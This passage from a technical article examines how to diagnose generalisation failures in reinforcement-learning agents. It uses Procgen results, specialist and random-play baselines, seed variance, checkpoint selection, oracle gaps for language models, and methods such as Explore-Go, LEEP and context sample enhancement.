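| Heist | 4.42 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 3.15 |

With sampled actions, the agents clearly did better than random play on new levels in five of the eight games. The results for BigFish and BossFight were inconclusive because the runs differed so much. In Heist, the average score was slightly below that of random play, but the difference could easily be chance.

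Beating random play is weak evidence of skill. In Dodgeball, the agents' score of 1.09 is clearly above the random-play floor of 0.47 but below Procgen's minimum of 1.5, which is based on the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen. An evaluator who wants stronger evidence could use the score of a blind agent like this as a second, stricter floor.

### One network, two scores

In Miner, the same trained networks scored five times the floor when they sampled their actions and about half the floor when they always took the most probable action. This happened in all six runs. An evaluator who tested only with the most probable actions would conclude that the agents had learned nothing useful or had completely failed to generalise.

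Always taking the most probable action can make a good policy worse than random. Suppose an agent in a dead end gives a 40% probability to walking into the wall and 30% to each of two moves that lead out. If it samples from these probabilities, it gets out within a few steps, and random play would also get out. If it always takes the most probable action, it walks into the wall for the rest of the episode, because the picture on the screen never changes and so it keeps making the same choice.

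Keshari considers this kind of repetition plausible. He didn't isolate it, but he did test a rival explanation. Procgen offers 15 actions in every game, but only five have different effects in Miner. An agent that prefers to move left may therefore split that preference among three equivalent actions, leaving a less favoured move as the single most probable action. When Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing, Miner's score fell from 0.60 to 0.47 instead of recovering.

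Always taking the most probable action sometimes scores higher than sampling, as it did in all six FruitBot runs, so no simple correction converts one kind of score into the other. In DQN and similar algorithms, the trained policy takes the highest-valued action. PPO trains a policy that samples its actions, so always taking the most probable one tests a different policy.

Researchers often leave this choice to their software. Keshari checked the published code of twelve earlier Procgen projects, eleven of which tested agents on new levels. All eleven sampled their PPO-style agents' actions, but in nine of them the code that runs the evaluation doesn't explicitly choose sampling. This doesn't harm comparisons within a project, but someone who re-evaluates the same agents with another program could get a very different score.

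Duplicate actions also make policy entropy, another common check on training, unreliable. Entropy is high when a policy spreads its probability over many actions, which practitioners may take as a sign that the agent hasn't finished learning. Miner's policies had 77% of the maximum entropy, but about two-thirds of that came from spreading probability over actions with identical effects, and the agents played far better than chance.

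### Heist and the cost of longer training

Heist gives 10 points for completing a level and nothing otherwise, so average scores convert into completion rates. The trained agents completed 29% of new levels when they sampled their actions and about 5% when they always took the most probable action. An agent acting at random completed 32%.

Keshari then trained Heist agents for 25 million steps. Their score on the training levels rose from 4.42 to 6.94, but their score on new levels rose only from 2.88 to 3.00, still below the floor of 3.15 for those levels.

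He trained no specialists on the new levels. But the same generator produced both sets of levels, so they should be about equally hard, and the agents' own training score can serve as a rough substitute for a specialist's. With 10 as the best possible score, the shortfall splits as follows.

| | Total shortfall on new levels | Poor training | Poor generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million steps | 7.12 | 5.58 | 1.54 |
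| 25 million steps | 7.00 | 3.06 | 3.94 |

The total stays nearly the same, while its make-up changes. In the shorter runs, the agents failed mostly because they had not learned even their training levels well. By 25 million steps they had learned those levels much better, but none of the improvement carried over to new ones. From the test scores alone, the extra training would seem to have done nothing.

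The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16. This changed how much data went into each update and cut the number of updates from 1,953 to about 381, so the number of steps may not be the only cause. The substitute for the specialist is also imperfect, because a real specialist would have had only 100 levels to learn instead of 200.

The two sets of levels may also differ slightly in difficulty, which an evaluator can check by scoring random play on both. On Heist, random play scored 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the new ones. That 0.39-point gap is within the margin of error, but it is about a quarter of the 1.54-point gap that the agents showed after 8 million steps of training.

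### Why a small gap can mean little learning

A trained agent, like one that plays at random, can have a small generalisation gap because its score on the training levels is too low to fall much further. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Procgen, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) noted that some of their gaps were small only because the agents did poorly on both the training and test levels.

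Keshari's comparison of two networks in BigFish is a clear example of the difference between poor generalisation and poor training. It compares the standard IMPALA network with one that combines image features at several scales. Each average comes from three runs.

| | Standard network | Multi-scale network |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 2.10 | 6.70 |
| New levels | 1.22 | 4.42 |
| Generalisation gap | 0.88 | 2.29 |
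| Margin over random play, training levels | 1.20 | 5.80 |
| Margin over random play, new levels | 0.38 | 3.58 |
| Share of the margin kept | 32% | 62% |

The multi-scale network scored more than three times as much as the standard network on new levels and kept about twice as large a share of what it had learned. The standard network generalises better only in the sense that its generalisation gap is smaller. Three runs per design are too few to recommend one network over the other, but they do show how the ranking can reverse depending on the measure.

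An agent that scores poorly on both sets may still have learned something, though. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) examined methods that generate their own practice levels. Agents trained this way did poorly on both the original training levels and the test levels, so the gap between their training and test scores was small. But they tended to do well on levels like those they had practised on, so they had learned skills that didn't suit the original levels. The training score therefore has to come from the settings in which the agent practised.

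The same problem can affect a comparison between two gaps. After 25 million steps in Heist, the standard network's gap was 1.06 points larger than the multi-scale network's, a statistically significant difference. Keshari calls this weak evidence about generalisation because both networks scored close to the floor on new levels.

### Seeds and level draws

All these comparisons use averages over training runs, and two runs that differ only in their random seed can perform very differently. A single bad run can make a sound method look like a training failure or, if it is the specialist's run, hide poor generalisation.

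The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the difference in question. A common approximation for comparing two averages is

seeds for each agent ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference to be detected. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, reaches 16 seeds for a gain of 5 percentage points and about a hundred for a gain of 2, which fits a standard deviation of about 5 points. It warns that σ must be the spread between independent runs. The ups and downs of the score within one run are a different quantity.

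Suppose the scores of Agents A and B vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 30. A difference of 410 points would be obvious with two or three seeds. Confirming a 30-point difference would take about 16 seeds each for the agent and its specialist, although far fewer would show that the difference is small compared with 410.

Many studies don't report this variation. *SoK* (2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply reinforcement learning to cybersecurity and found that 38 discussed neither multiple training runs nor variance. Only 22 trained several agents and analysed how much they differed.

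The choice of test levels also adds variation. By default, Procgen picks the levels for each evaluation at random. Keshari compared the two network designs on three different draws of new Heist levels, using the same trained agents each time. The p-value for the difference ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so whether the difference counted as significant depended on the draw. Fixing the draws in advance and using the same ones for the agent, the specialist and random play removes this source of disagreement.

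### Which version of the agent to test

An agent's performance can also fall during training, so the version a researcher tests may be worse than an earlier one. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) trained PPO on seven simulated control tasks with 30 seeds each. They measured each version's performance by running it from 500 starting states.

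The latest version of an agent can perform worse than the best one so far. On a scale from 0 (no drop) to 1 (a drop to the average of all versions, or lower), the median drop was 0.02 for Lunar Lander and 0.44 for Walker2d. Stopping a typical Walker2d run at an arbitrary moment would therefore lose nearly half of the best version's advantage over the average.

Echevarrieta and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which version of a policy to report: the last one, the one that did best in recent training episodes, and the one that did best in separate validation episodes. Each validation used five episodes, and validating added about 20% to the resources needed for training. Excluding ties, validation picked a better version than the last one in 66% of cases where performance had fallen a little, 95% where it had fallen moderately, and all cases where it had fallen a lot. Training episodes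 were a less reliable guide, possibly because the algorithm had used the same data to update the policy.

These experiments involved one algorithm and no change of setting, but the choice of which version to report matters just as much in a test of generalisation. If a researcher reports the last version of the specialist and the best version of the agent, the second bracket shrinks only because the two were chosen differently. Researchers should choose both versions by the same rule. They should also keep the validation episodes separate from the test episodes, which the Pac-Man study did not do.

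In six of the eleven projects that Keshari examined, the reported test score was a running average over recent episodes, collected while training continued. Such an average combines scores from several versions of the policy. It may be adequate for following progress, but a specialist comparison needs one fixed policy on each side.

### Learning curves on both sets

Plotting training and test scores throughout training shows whether an agent stopped improving early or was still learning when training ended, which a final score can't show. If the training curve rises while the test curve stays flat, the agent is learning things that don't carry over to the test settings. If both curves are flat and low, the training itself has stalled.

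*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* shows the first pattern with simulated robots. A PPO agent was trained in a single fixed environment, and its training score rose steadily. Its score in environments with altered physics improved at first, then became unstable or stopped improving. The early improvement means that some of what the agent learned transferred.

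Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on the same fixed sequence of Procgen levels in every episode. In most games, the training curves showed the agents becoming competent at the first several levels. But when the researchers tested them with the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing general. Training curves alone would have given what the researchers call "an illusion of meaningful progress".

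Language models can show the same divergence. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train small models to answer questions about what characters in a story or conversation believe. Accuracy on question sets from other sources stayed flat throughout training. One model exceeded 90% on yes-or-no questions about false beliefs, but did not meaningfully improve on questions about the same conversations that required a list as the answer.

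When both curves are flat, the cause may be an ordinary problem with the training updates. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, studied agents that stopped improving at a mediocre level. In some cases the agents had explored enough and their networks were large enough, but each update relied on a sample of experience that had become a poor guide to the true objective. Smaller updates or more data per update helped, and with more than a million parallel environments, performance kept improving for a trillion steps.

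An agent stuck in this way would also score badly in a new setting, and a specialist trained the same way might get stuck too. If both got stuck, the split would correctly attribute most of the shortfall to training. Keshari notes that his own 8-million-step runs, which used only 16 parallel environments, may have had this problem.

### When training on the test makes no difference

With language models, the specialist comparison has given a surprising result. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, used reinforcement learning to train two sizes of the model Qwen2.5 on three sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions. One copy of each model practised on a benchmark's training questions. Another copy, the "oracle", practised on the test questions themselves. Both then answered the test questions. The Oracle Performance Gap, or OPG, is

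OPG = (oracle's score − score of the model trained on the training questions) / oracle's score

This measure is the second bracket of the split divided by the specialist's score. It would be 87% for Agent A and 33% for Agent B. Unlike the generalisation gap, it does not depend on how well a model does on its own training questions. The table gives the percentage of test questions that the larger model (7 billion parameters) answered correctly.

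| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66% |
| HeadQA (medical) | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53% |

For the smaller model, the OPG ranged from −0.77% to 1.07%. It also stayed small with a second algorithm, another family of models and three more benchmarks.

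Chen and colleagues conclude that keeping test questions out of training is no longer enough to measure generalisation in models trained by reinforcement learning. They argue that if training on the test questions themselves gives no advantage, the test can't distinguish a model that has learned to reason from one that has picked up patterns shared by the training and test questions.

A near-zero OPG can also result from successful generalisation to similar questions. The scores before training, which serve as the floor here, help to judge whether it does. On HeadQA, practice on the test questions raised the larger model's score by 23.4 points and practice on the training questions raised it by 23.0, so 98% of a large gain carried over. On MATH, the smaller model's score rose only from 62.2% to 64.6% with either set of questions, so there was little learning to carry over.

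In the first bracket, the larger model still got 26% of the MATH test questions wrong after training on those same questions, so almost none of its remaining errors can be due to the questions being new. A different training method might well have produced a higher score from the same questions, although Chen and colleagues treat the oracle as an upper bound.

For contrast, models trained to imitate written solutions had OPGs of about 5% to 36%. But in some cases this training lowered performance. The larger model's score on MATH fell from 68.8% to 42.0% after it imitated worked solutions to the training questions, and even its oracle reached only 64.2%, below the starting score. The comparison therefore partly reflects whether each kind of training worked.

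### Looking beyond the average

Chen and colleagues then looked for weaknesses that an average over similar questions might hide. They divided mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate copy of the model on each. The five copies of the larger model had almost the same average score over all levels, between 78.6% and 80.1%. But on the hardest problems, the copy trained on the easiest ones scored 52%, the same as before training, while the copy trained on the hardest ones scored 64%. This 12-point difference did not show up in the average scores. The copy trained on the hardest problems served as a specialist, because it was tested on the same questions it had practised on.

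Another test measured how the effect of training changed as problems became less like the training material. The researchers trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five groups of 80 problems, each less similar to the training set than the last. The larger model gained 7.25 percentage points on the most similar group and lost 2.5 points on the least similar. The steady decline across the groups is more convincing than the final loss, which amounts to only two problems out of 80.

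They also rewrote problems to include a false rule, for example that speed is time divided by distance. The trained models often ignored the false rule and used the real one. The larger model's accuracy dropped from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on these. Three reviewers judged about 95% of a sample of the rewritten problems solvable, so impossible questions can't account for much of the drop. But the paper gives no score for the untrained model on the rewritten problems, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning caused this failure. It also gives no score for a model trained on problems of this kind, so we can't tell how easily training would fix it.

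### Reading the four scores together

The table below gives invented scores out of 500 and the most likely diagnosis for each pattern. We assume several seeds, one fixed version of each agent, and the same rule for choosing actions throughout.

| Training score | Test score | Random floor | Specialist | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 440 | 20 | 470 | The agent generalises well |
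| 480 | 250 | 20 | 470 | About half of the learnable skill carries over |
| 480 | 60 | 20 | 470 | Poor generalisation: the agent learned little beyond its training setting |
| 150 | 60 | 20 | 90 | Poor training: the method does badly in both settings |
| 25 | 22 | 20 | 470 | Training failed, so the small gap says nothing about generalisation |
| 480 | 25 | 20 | 25 | The test is impossible or too hard for this method and budget, so generalisation can't be judged |
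| 480 | 5 | 20 | 470 | The agent does worse than chance: check the rule for choosing actions, then look for repetitive behaviour or a wrong goal |
| 480 | 200 | 20 | 60 | The specialist trained badly and is not a useful reference |

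## Why the two causes cannot be fully separated

Comparing an agent with a specialist splits the agent's shortfall into a part due to poor training and a part due to poor generalisation. These parts would be fairly easy to separate for a program that learns from a fixed set of labelled pictures, because the pictures stay the same however well the program does. But a reinforcement-learning agent collects its own data. If it finds a good route through a maze early on, it will mostly follow that route for the rest of its training, and its training score won't suffer. If it then fails a test that starts in a corridor it has rarely visited, the failure can be described as poor training, because it had too little practice there, and also as poor generalisation, because it couldn't apply what it had learned elsewhere.

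### Equal training scores, unequal coverage

In their 2023 study of diverse replay, Weltevrede and colleagues trained DQN agents in the four-room grid, always from the same 40 starting situations and for 500,000 steps each. Every agent took fewer random actions as training went on, but this decline lasted 50,000 steps in one group and the full 500,000 in another. All the groups had nearly the same training score, but the agents that explored for longer chose the best action in more of the states they could have visited and scored higher from new starting situations.

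The researchers call a state reachable if some sequence of actions could take the agent there from a starting state used in training. In the four rooms, the agent can walk to any square and face any direction, but it cannot move the goal or the doorways. One test set kept the training layouts and changed only the agent's position and direction, so every test state was reachable. The other also rearranged the doorways in ways that never occurred in training, so every test state was unreachable. Longer exploration raised scores on both test sets.

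In the reachable test, poor generalisation is hard to tell apart from unfinished training. An agent that had memorised the right action for every reachable state would score perfectly, so a low score means that the agent hasn't fully learned its training environment. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) remark in *Explore-Go* that "generalisation" may not be the best word here. But a specialist that practised from the test positions would learn to handle them, so the split would count the loss as poor generalisation.

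### How exploring helps with states the agent never sees

It is less obvious why exploration should help when the doorways are somewhere new. *Explore-Go* offers an explanation using a tiny cross-shaped world, where the agent starts at the end of one arm and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training tasks has its own starting arm and background colour. If the background is red when the agent starts at the top and blue when it starts on the right, an agent that always takes the shortest route moves down when it sees red and left when it sees blue, so it can choose correctly by colour alone.

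The agent can also step from the end of one arm to the end of the next. If it explores this way, it will sometimes be on the right-hand arm with a red background, where moving down is wrong. Once it has practised on every arm with every colour, the colour no longer predicts the correct move and the agent has to use its position.

Normally trained PPO agents mastered all four tasks but did not reliably perform well with a new background colour. A second group began each training episode with up to eight random steps and learned only from the steps that followed. These agents learned more slowly but reached similar training scores, and they did significantly better with the new colour.

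On new levels of Procgen, the same method made no significant difference in 11 of the 16 games, and it may have helped in three and hurt in two. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploring policy rarely reached interesting new starting points. The agent also had less data to learn from, because the exploratory steps counted towards its budget.

Exploration can also make an agent's value estimates worse. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024), adding some random steps to a DQN agent's stored experience in the four rooms hardly changed its training score and slightly raised its score on unseen layouts, but made its value estimates less accurate on average across the training layouts. A value target relies on the estimate for the next state, and a random step may lead to a state where the agent has never tried the action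 it would choose.

Explore-Go reduces this problem because the agent plays normally from wherever the exploration ends and learns where its own choices lead. It generalised better than a method that explored throughout training, even though that method tried more of the possible states and actions. With PPO, Explore-Go lowered the training score but raised the test score. The researchers acknowledge they have not fully isolated the trade-off between coverage and accuracy.

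The wrong values are training errors because they are for states in the agent's own training settings. The agent seldom visits those states in training, so the errors barely affect the training score, but they can lower the test score.

Even a trained agent can be improved without new training settings. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) trained several new networks to copy an agent's behaviour and averaged their outputs. When the networks were trained on a varied set of states, all from the original training settings, their average did significantly better in unseen settings than the agent they had copied. Their proof uses results about infinitely wide networks and assumes that the test settings differ from the training settings by a symmetry. In one example, a robot arm is trained with its shoulder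 at four points on a circle around the goal, then tested with its shoulder anywhere on that circle. The same benefits appeared in experiments where these assumptions don't hold.

### Uncertainty that training does not prepare for

An agent that has explored its training settings thoroughly is still uncertain about new ones. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that ordinary training does not reward an agent for preparing for this uncertainty.

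An image-guessing game illustrates the argument. At the start of an episode, the agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to name it. A correct guess scores 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess scores −1, and the agent has to guess again. For the training pictures, the best policy is to give the right label every time.

Suppose the agent then sees a new picture. Given what it learned in training, there is a 60% chance that the item is a shirt, 30% that it is a coat and 10% that it is a dress. If an episode lasts at most 20 guesses, the average returns are as follows.

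| Strategy | Average return |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | −8 |
| Guess at random, each label equally often | −2.0 |
| Guess at random, using the best probabilities | −1.7 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat", then "dress" | −0.5 |

An agent that always guesses "shirt" is wrong 20 times in a row in 40% of these episodes. Going through the labels in order works far better, but the agent needs to remember its earlier guesses. Without a memory, it does best by guessing at random. If pᵢ is the probability that label i is correct and qᵢ is the chance of guessing it, the average number of mistakes, ignoring the limit, is

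p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + p₃/q₃ − 1

This is smallest when each qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ, which here means guessing "shirt" about 47% of the time, "coat" 33% and "dress" 19%.

Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN agent to play the game with real pictures, and it learned to repeat the same guess. They compared it with two variants, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that worked through the labels in order of likelihood. All three performed equally well in training, but both variants did better on new pictures.

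A specialist trained on the test pictures could score 0, so the split would attribute the whole 8-point loss to poor generalisation. But the agent would recover 7.5 of those points by trying the labels one after another, without getting any better at recognising clothes. Once it could name all the training pictures, a plan for correcting mistakes could no longer improve its training score.

Many possible worlds are consistent with what the agent saw in training, and the agent doesn't know which of them a test episode takes place in. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP (a POMDP is a decision process in which the agent can't observe everything that matters). They prove that if the agent starts with the right probabilities for the possible worlds, its expected test return equals its expected return in the epistemic POMDP. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP generally needs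 memory, and the policy that is best in training can do arbitrarily worse.

For example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a map, which always works in the zoos where it trained. Training therefore favours the map. In new zoos, the map is the better choice only if the robot reads more than 95% of unfamiliar maps correctly.

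In *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, Ghosh (2021) gives the same explanation for why agents get stuck in mazes, which may also have happened to Keshari's Miner agents. When PPO was trained on only 50 levels of Procgen's Maze game, its score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from.

Ghosh and colleagues designed LEEP to address this. It trains four policies on overlapping selections of the training levels and penalises each policy for departing from a combination of all four. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. A plain mixture of separately trained policies also beat PPO in Maze, but by a smaller margin, so some of LEEP's advantage may come simply from combining several policies.

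### When no single policy is best in both settings

Sometimes no policy an agent could learn would do well in both the training and test settings. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, propose that a benchmark should allow at least one policy to be optimal in every training and test setting. Changing a background texture meets this condition, because the best action stays the same.

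If gravity changes but isn't shown to the agent, a single observation usually doesn't reveal the change, because many simulated robots observe only the positions and velocities of their joints. In an invented example, a robot has to choose between two ways of pushing off the ground.

| | Normal gravity | Low gravity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push hard | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Push gently | 40 | 90 | 65 |

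A robot trained in normal gravity learns to push hard, which works best there, but it scores 20 in low gravity, where a specialist scores 90. The split would count the 70-point difference as poor generalisation, even though a robot that can't detect gravity could gain those points only by losing 60 in normal gravity.

Irpan and Song suggest giving the policy the value of gravity as an input, or giving it recent observations and actions from which it could infer that value. Either change allows one policy to be optimal in both settings, but the agent still has to learn that policy. If gravity never varied in training, the agent has no experience of how a different value should affect its choice of actions.

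An evaluator who can't change the agent's inputs can use a fairer reference than the specialist, such as an agent with the same inputs trained in both settings. Even with better inputs, an agent may be unable to learn the best policy for each setting. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a 2023 result that for certain families of settings, no method can find the best policy for every setting in the family.

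### What stopping early does to the split

The sizes of the two parts also depend on when training stops. Estermann and colleagues trained PPO agents on small logic puzzles and tested them on larger versions. From each training run, they picked the version of the agent that did best on the small puzzles and the version that did best on the large ones. The table shows the share of large puzzles each version solved.

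| Puzzle | Best version on small puzzles | Best version on large puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Netslide | 18.6% | 18.0% |
| Same Game | 9.4% | 18.1% |
| Untangle | 87.3% | 93.7% |

They suggest that agents may first learn a policy that generalises and then overfit to the training puzzles. The last column somewhat overstates performance, because the researchers used the test setting to choose those versions. Results also varied a lot between training runs, with individual Netslide agents solving between 11.2% and 23.3% of the large puzzles.

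*Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (2026) also reports that more training did not reliably help. Among ten versions of a visual navigation agent, one trained for 80,000 steps matched neural responses better than one trained for 520,000. This is weaker evidence about behaviour.

The usual remedy is early stopping. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) recommends checking performance on a separate validation set throughout training to decide when to stop. Afterwards, a researcher can still use the best test score to measure how much performance was lost by following the stopping rule, as *Don't stop me now* (2026) does for supervised learning.

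Early stopping changes the split between the two causes as well as the score. Suppose an agent's test score peaks at 220 after 10 million steps and falls to 150 by 50 million, while its training score keeps rising. In the same example, a specialist scores 340 after 10 million steps and 470 after 50 million, and the best possible score is 500.

| When training stops | Poor training | Poor generalisation |
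|---|---|---|
| Both at 10 million steps | 160 | 120 |
| Both at 50 million steps | 30 | 320 |
| Agent at 10 million, specialist at 50 million | 30 | 250 |

The loss from poor generalisation is 120, 250 or 320 points, depending on the stopping rule. In the first two rows, both agents have the same budget. A good validation rule would produce the third row, because it would stop each agent near its own peak. An evaluator therefore has to report the stopping rule along with the split.

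Stopping the agent at 10 million steps also keeps its training score lower than it could have been. The agent does better in the test because it is, by that measure, less well trained.

### When the test setting is easier to learn from

A specialist may find it easier to learn than the original agent did. Suppose a maze has a single reward at the exit. The training episodes start far from the exit and the test episodes start beside it. The specialist finds the exit by chance in its first few episodes and soon scores 470. The original agent never finds it in training and scores 60 in the test. The split counts the 410-point gap as poor generalisation, although the original agent had learned nothing in training that it could carry over.

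A training score near zero would make it clear that training had failed. A score of 250 would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have learned part of the task badly or a narrow version of it well.

The bias can also go the other way, making the original agent's generalisation look better than it is. Cobbe and colleagues found that in many Procgen games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels raised the training score too. They attribute this to an implicit curriculum, in which the variety of levels helps the agent learn. A specialist trained on only a few hard test levels would not get that help, so it could score below what the algorithm can achieve and set too low a standard for the original agent.

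### Changing only the training data

Evaluators can get better evidence about the cause of a gap by changing the training data and keeping everything else the same. Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO for 200 million steps on sets of between 100 and 100,000 Procgen levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost all the games, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. The algorithm and the number of steps stayed the same, so training on too few levels must have caused the gap that disappeared.

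But wider training can help an agent to learn better as well as to generalise better, so the training score matters too.

| Change in training score | Change in test score | Likely effect of the new training data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rises | The agent learned something useful that the training score doesn't measure | Longer exploration in the four rooms |
| Rises | Rises | The agent learned better overall, and may also generalise better | Larger level sets in many Procgen games |
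| Falls | Rises | The agent gave up some training performance for broader skill | Explore-Go with PPO in the four rooms |
| Falls | No change, or falls | The budget may have been too small for the wider training | – |

The last result wouldn't show that narrow training was harmless. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) points out that training on more levels usually takes more steps. Giving both agents the same number of steps is a fair way to compare training efficiency, but it may end the wider training before its benefits appear. Repeating the comparison with more steps for both agents would help show whether this happened.

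### Generalising from one training setting

Training in more settings isn't always possible, for example when each new setting requires building another robot. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) presents a method for agents that train in a single setting. It uses knowledge of how a small change in the setting, such as slightly stronger gravity, would alter each step.

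The method, called context sample enhancement, takes a recorded step with next state s′ and reward r. It then estimates what would have happened if the context c had been different by a small amount Δc:

new s′ = s′ + (∂s′/∂c) × Δc

new r = r + (∂r/∂c) × Δc + (∂r/∂s′) × (∂s′/∂c) × Δc

Each derivative is the rate at which one quantity changes with another. The last term appears because the context also affects the reward through the next state.

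One of their test environments has a rule simple enough to check by hand. In a one-dimensional version, the next state is s + a + c, where s is the current state, a is the action and c is the context. The reward is the next state multiplied by c. With s = 0, a = 1 and c = 0.5, the next state is 1.5 and the reward is 0.75. If c were 0.6, the next state would be 1.6 and the reward 0.96. The method gives the right next state but a reward of 0.75 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.95. For c = 0.7, it gives a reward of 1.15 when the true reward is 1.19, so doubling the change in c raises the error from 0.01 to 0.04.

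Chapman and colleagues prove a similar result for value estimates. For a fixed policy, the error is at most proportional to the square of the distance from the training context, provided the states and rewards change smoothly and the discount factor is low enough.

They compared context sample enhancement with ordinary SAC and with SAC agents that practised in slightly varied contexts, training ten policies for each. They treated the varied practice as an idealised benchmark because it uses real data from nearby contexts. In the simple environment above, context sample enhancement did about as well as varied practice and much better than ordinary training. With a pendulum, it consistently beat ordinary training and sometimes beat varied practice by a wide margin. With a simulated cheetah that had to run at different speeds, it did about as well as varied practice, although ordinary training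 was best at speeds above 2.6. With a four-legged robot, it matched varied practice for most directions of travel but did worse for some.

This is an unusually informative causal test because the agent never visited another context, so better test scores must have come from the estimated steps. But every agent received the context as an input, and for the ordinary SAC agent that input never changed during training. Its network had no data on how to respond to other values, which may explain some of its poor scores.

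The method requires an agent that can observe the context and a designer who knows the derivatives. The version used in the control experiments also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. These conditions suit a simulator with known equations and a parameter such as mass or gravity. They don't cover a rearranged doorway or a new game rule, where a small change in the setting can completely alter what happens next.
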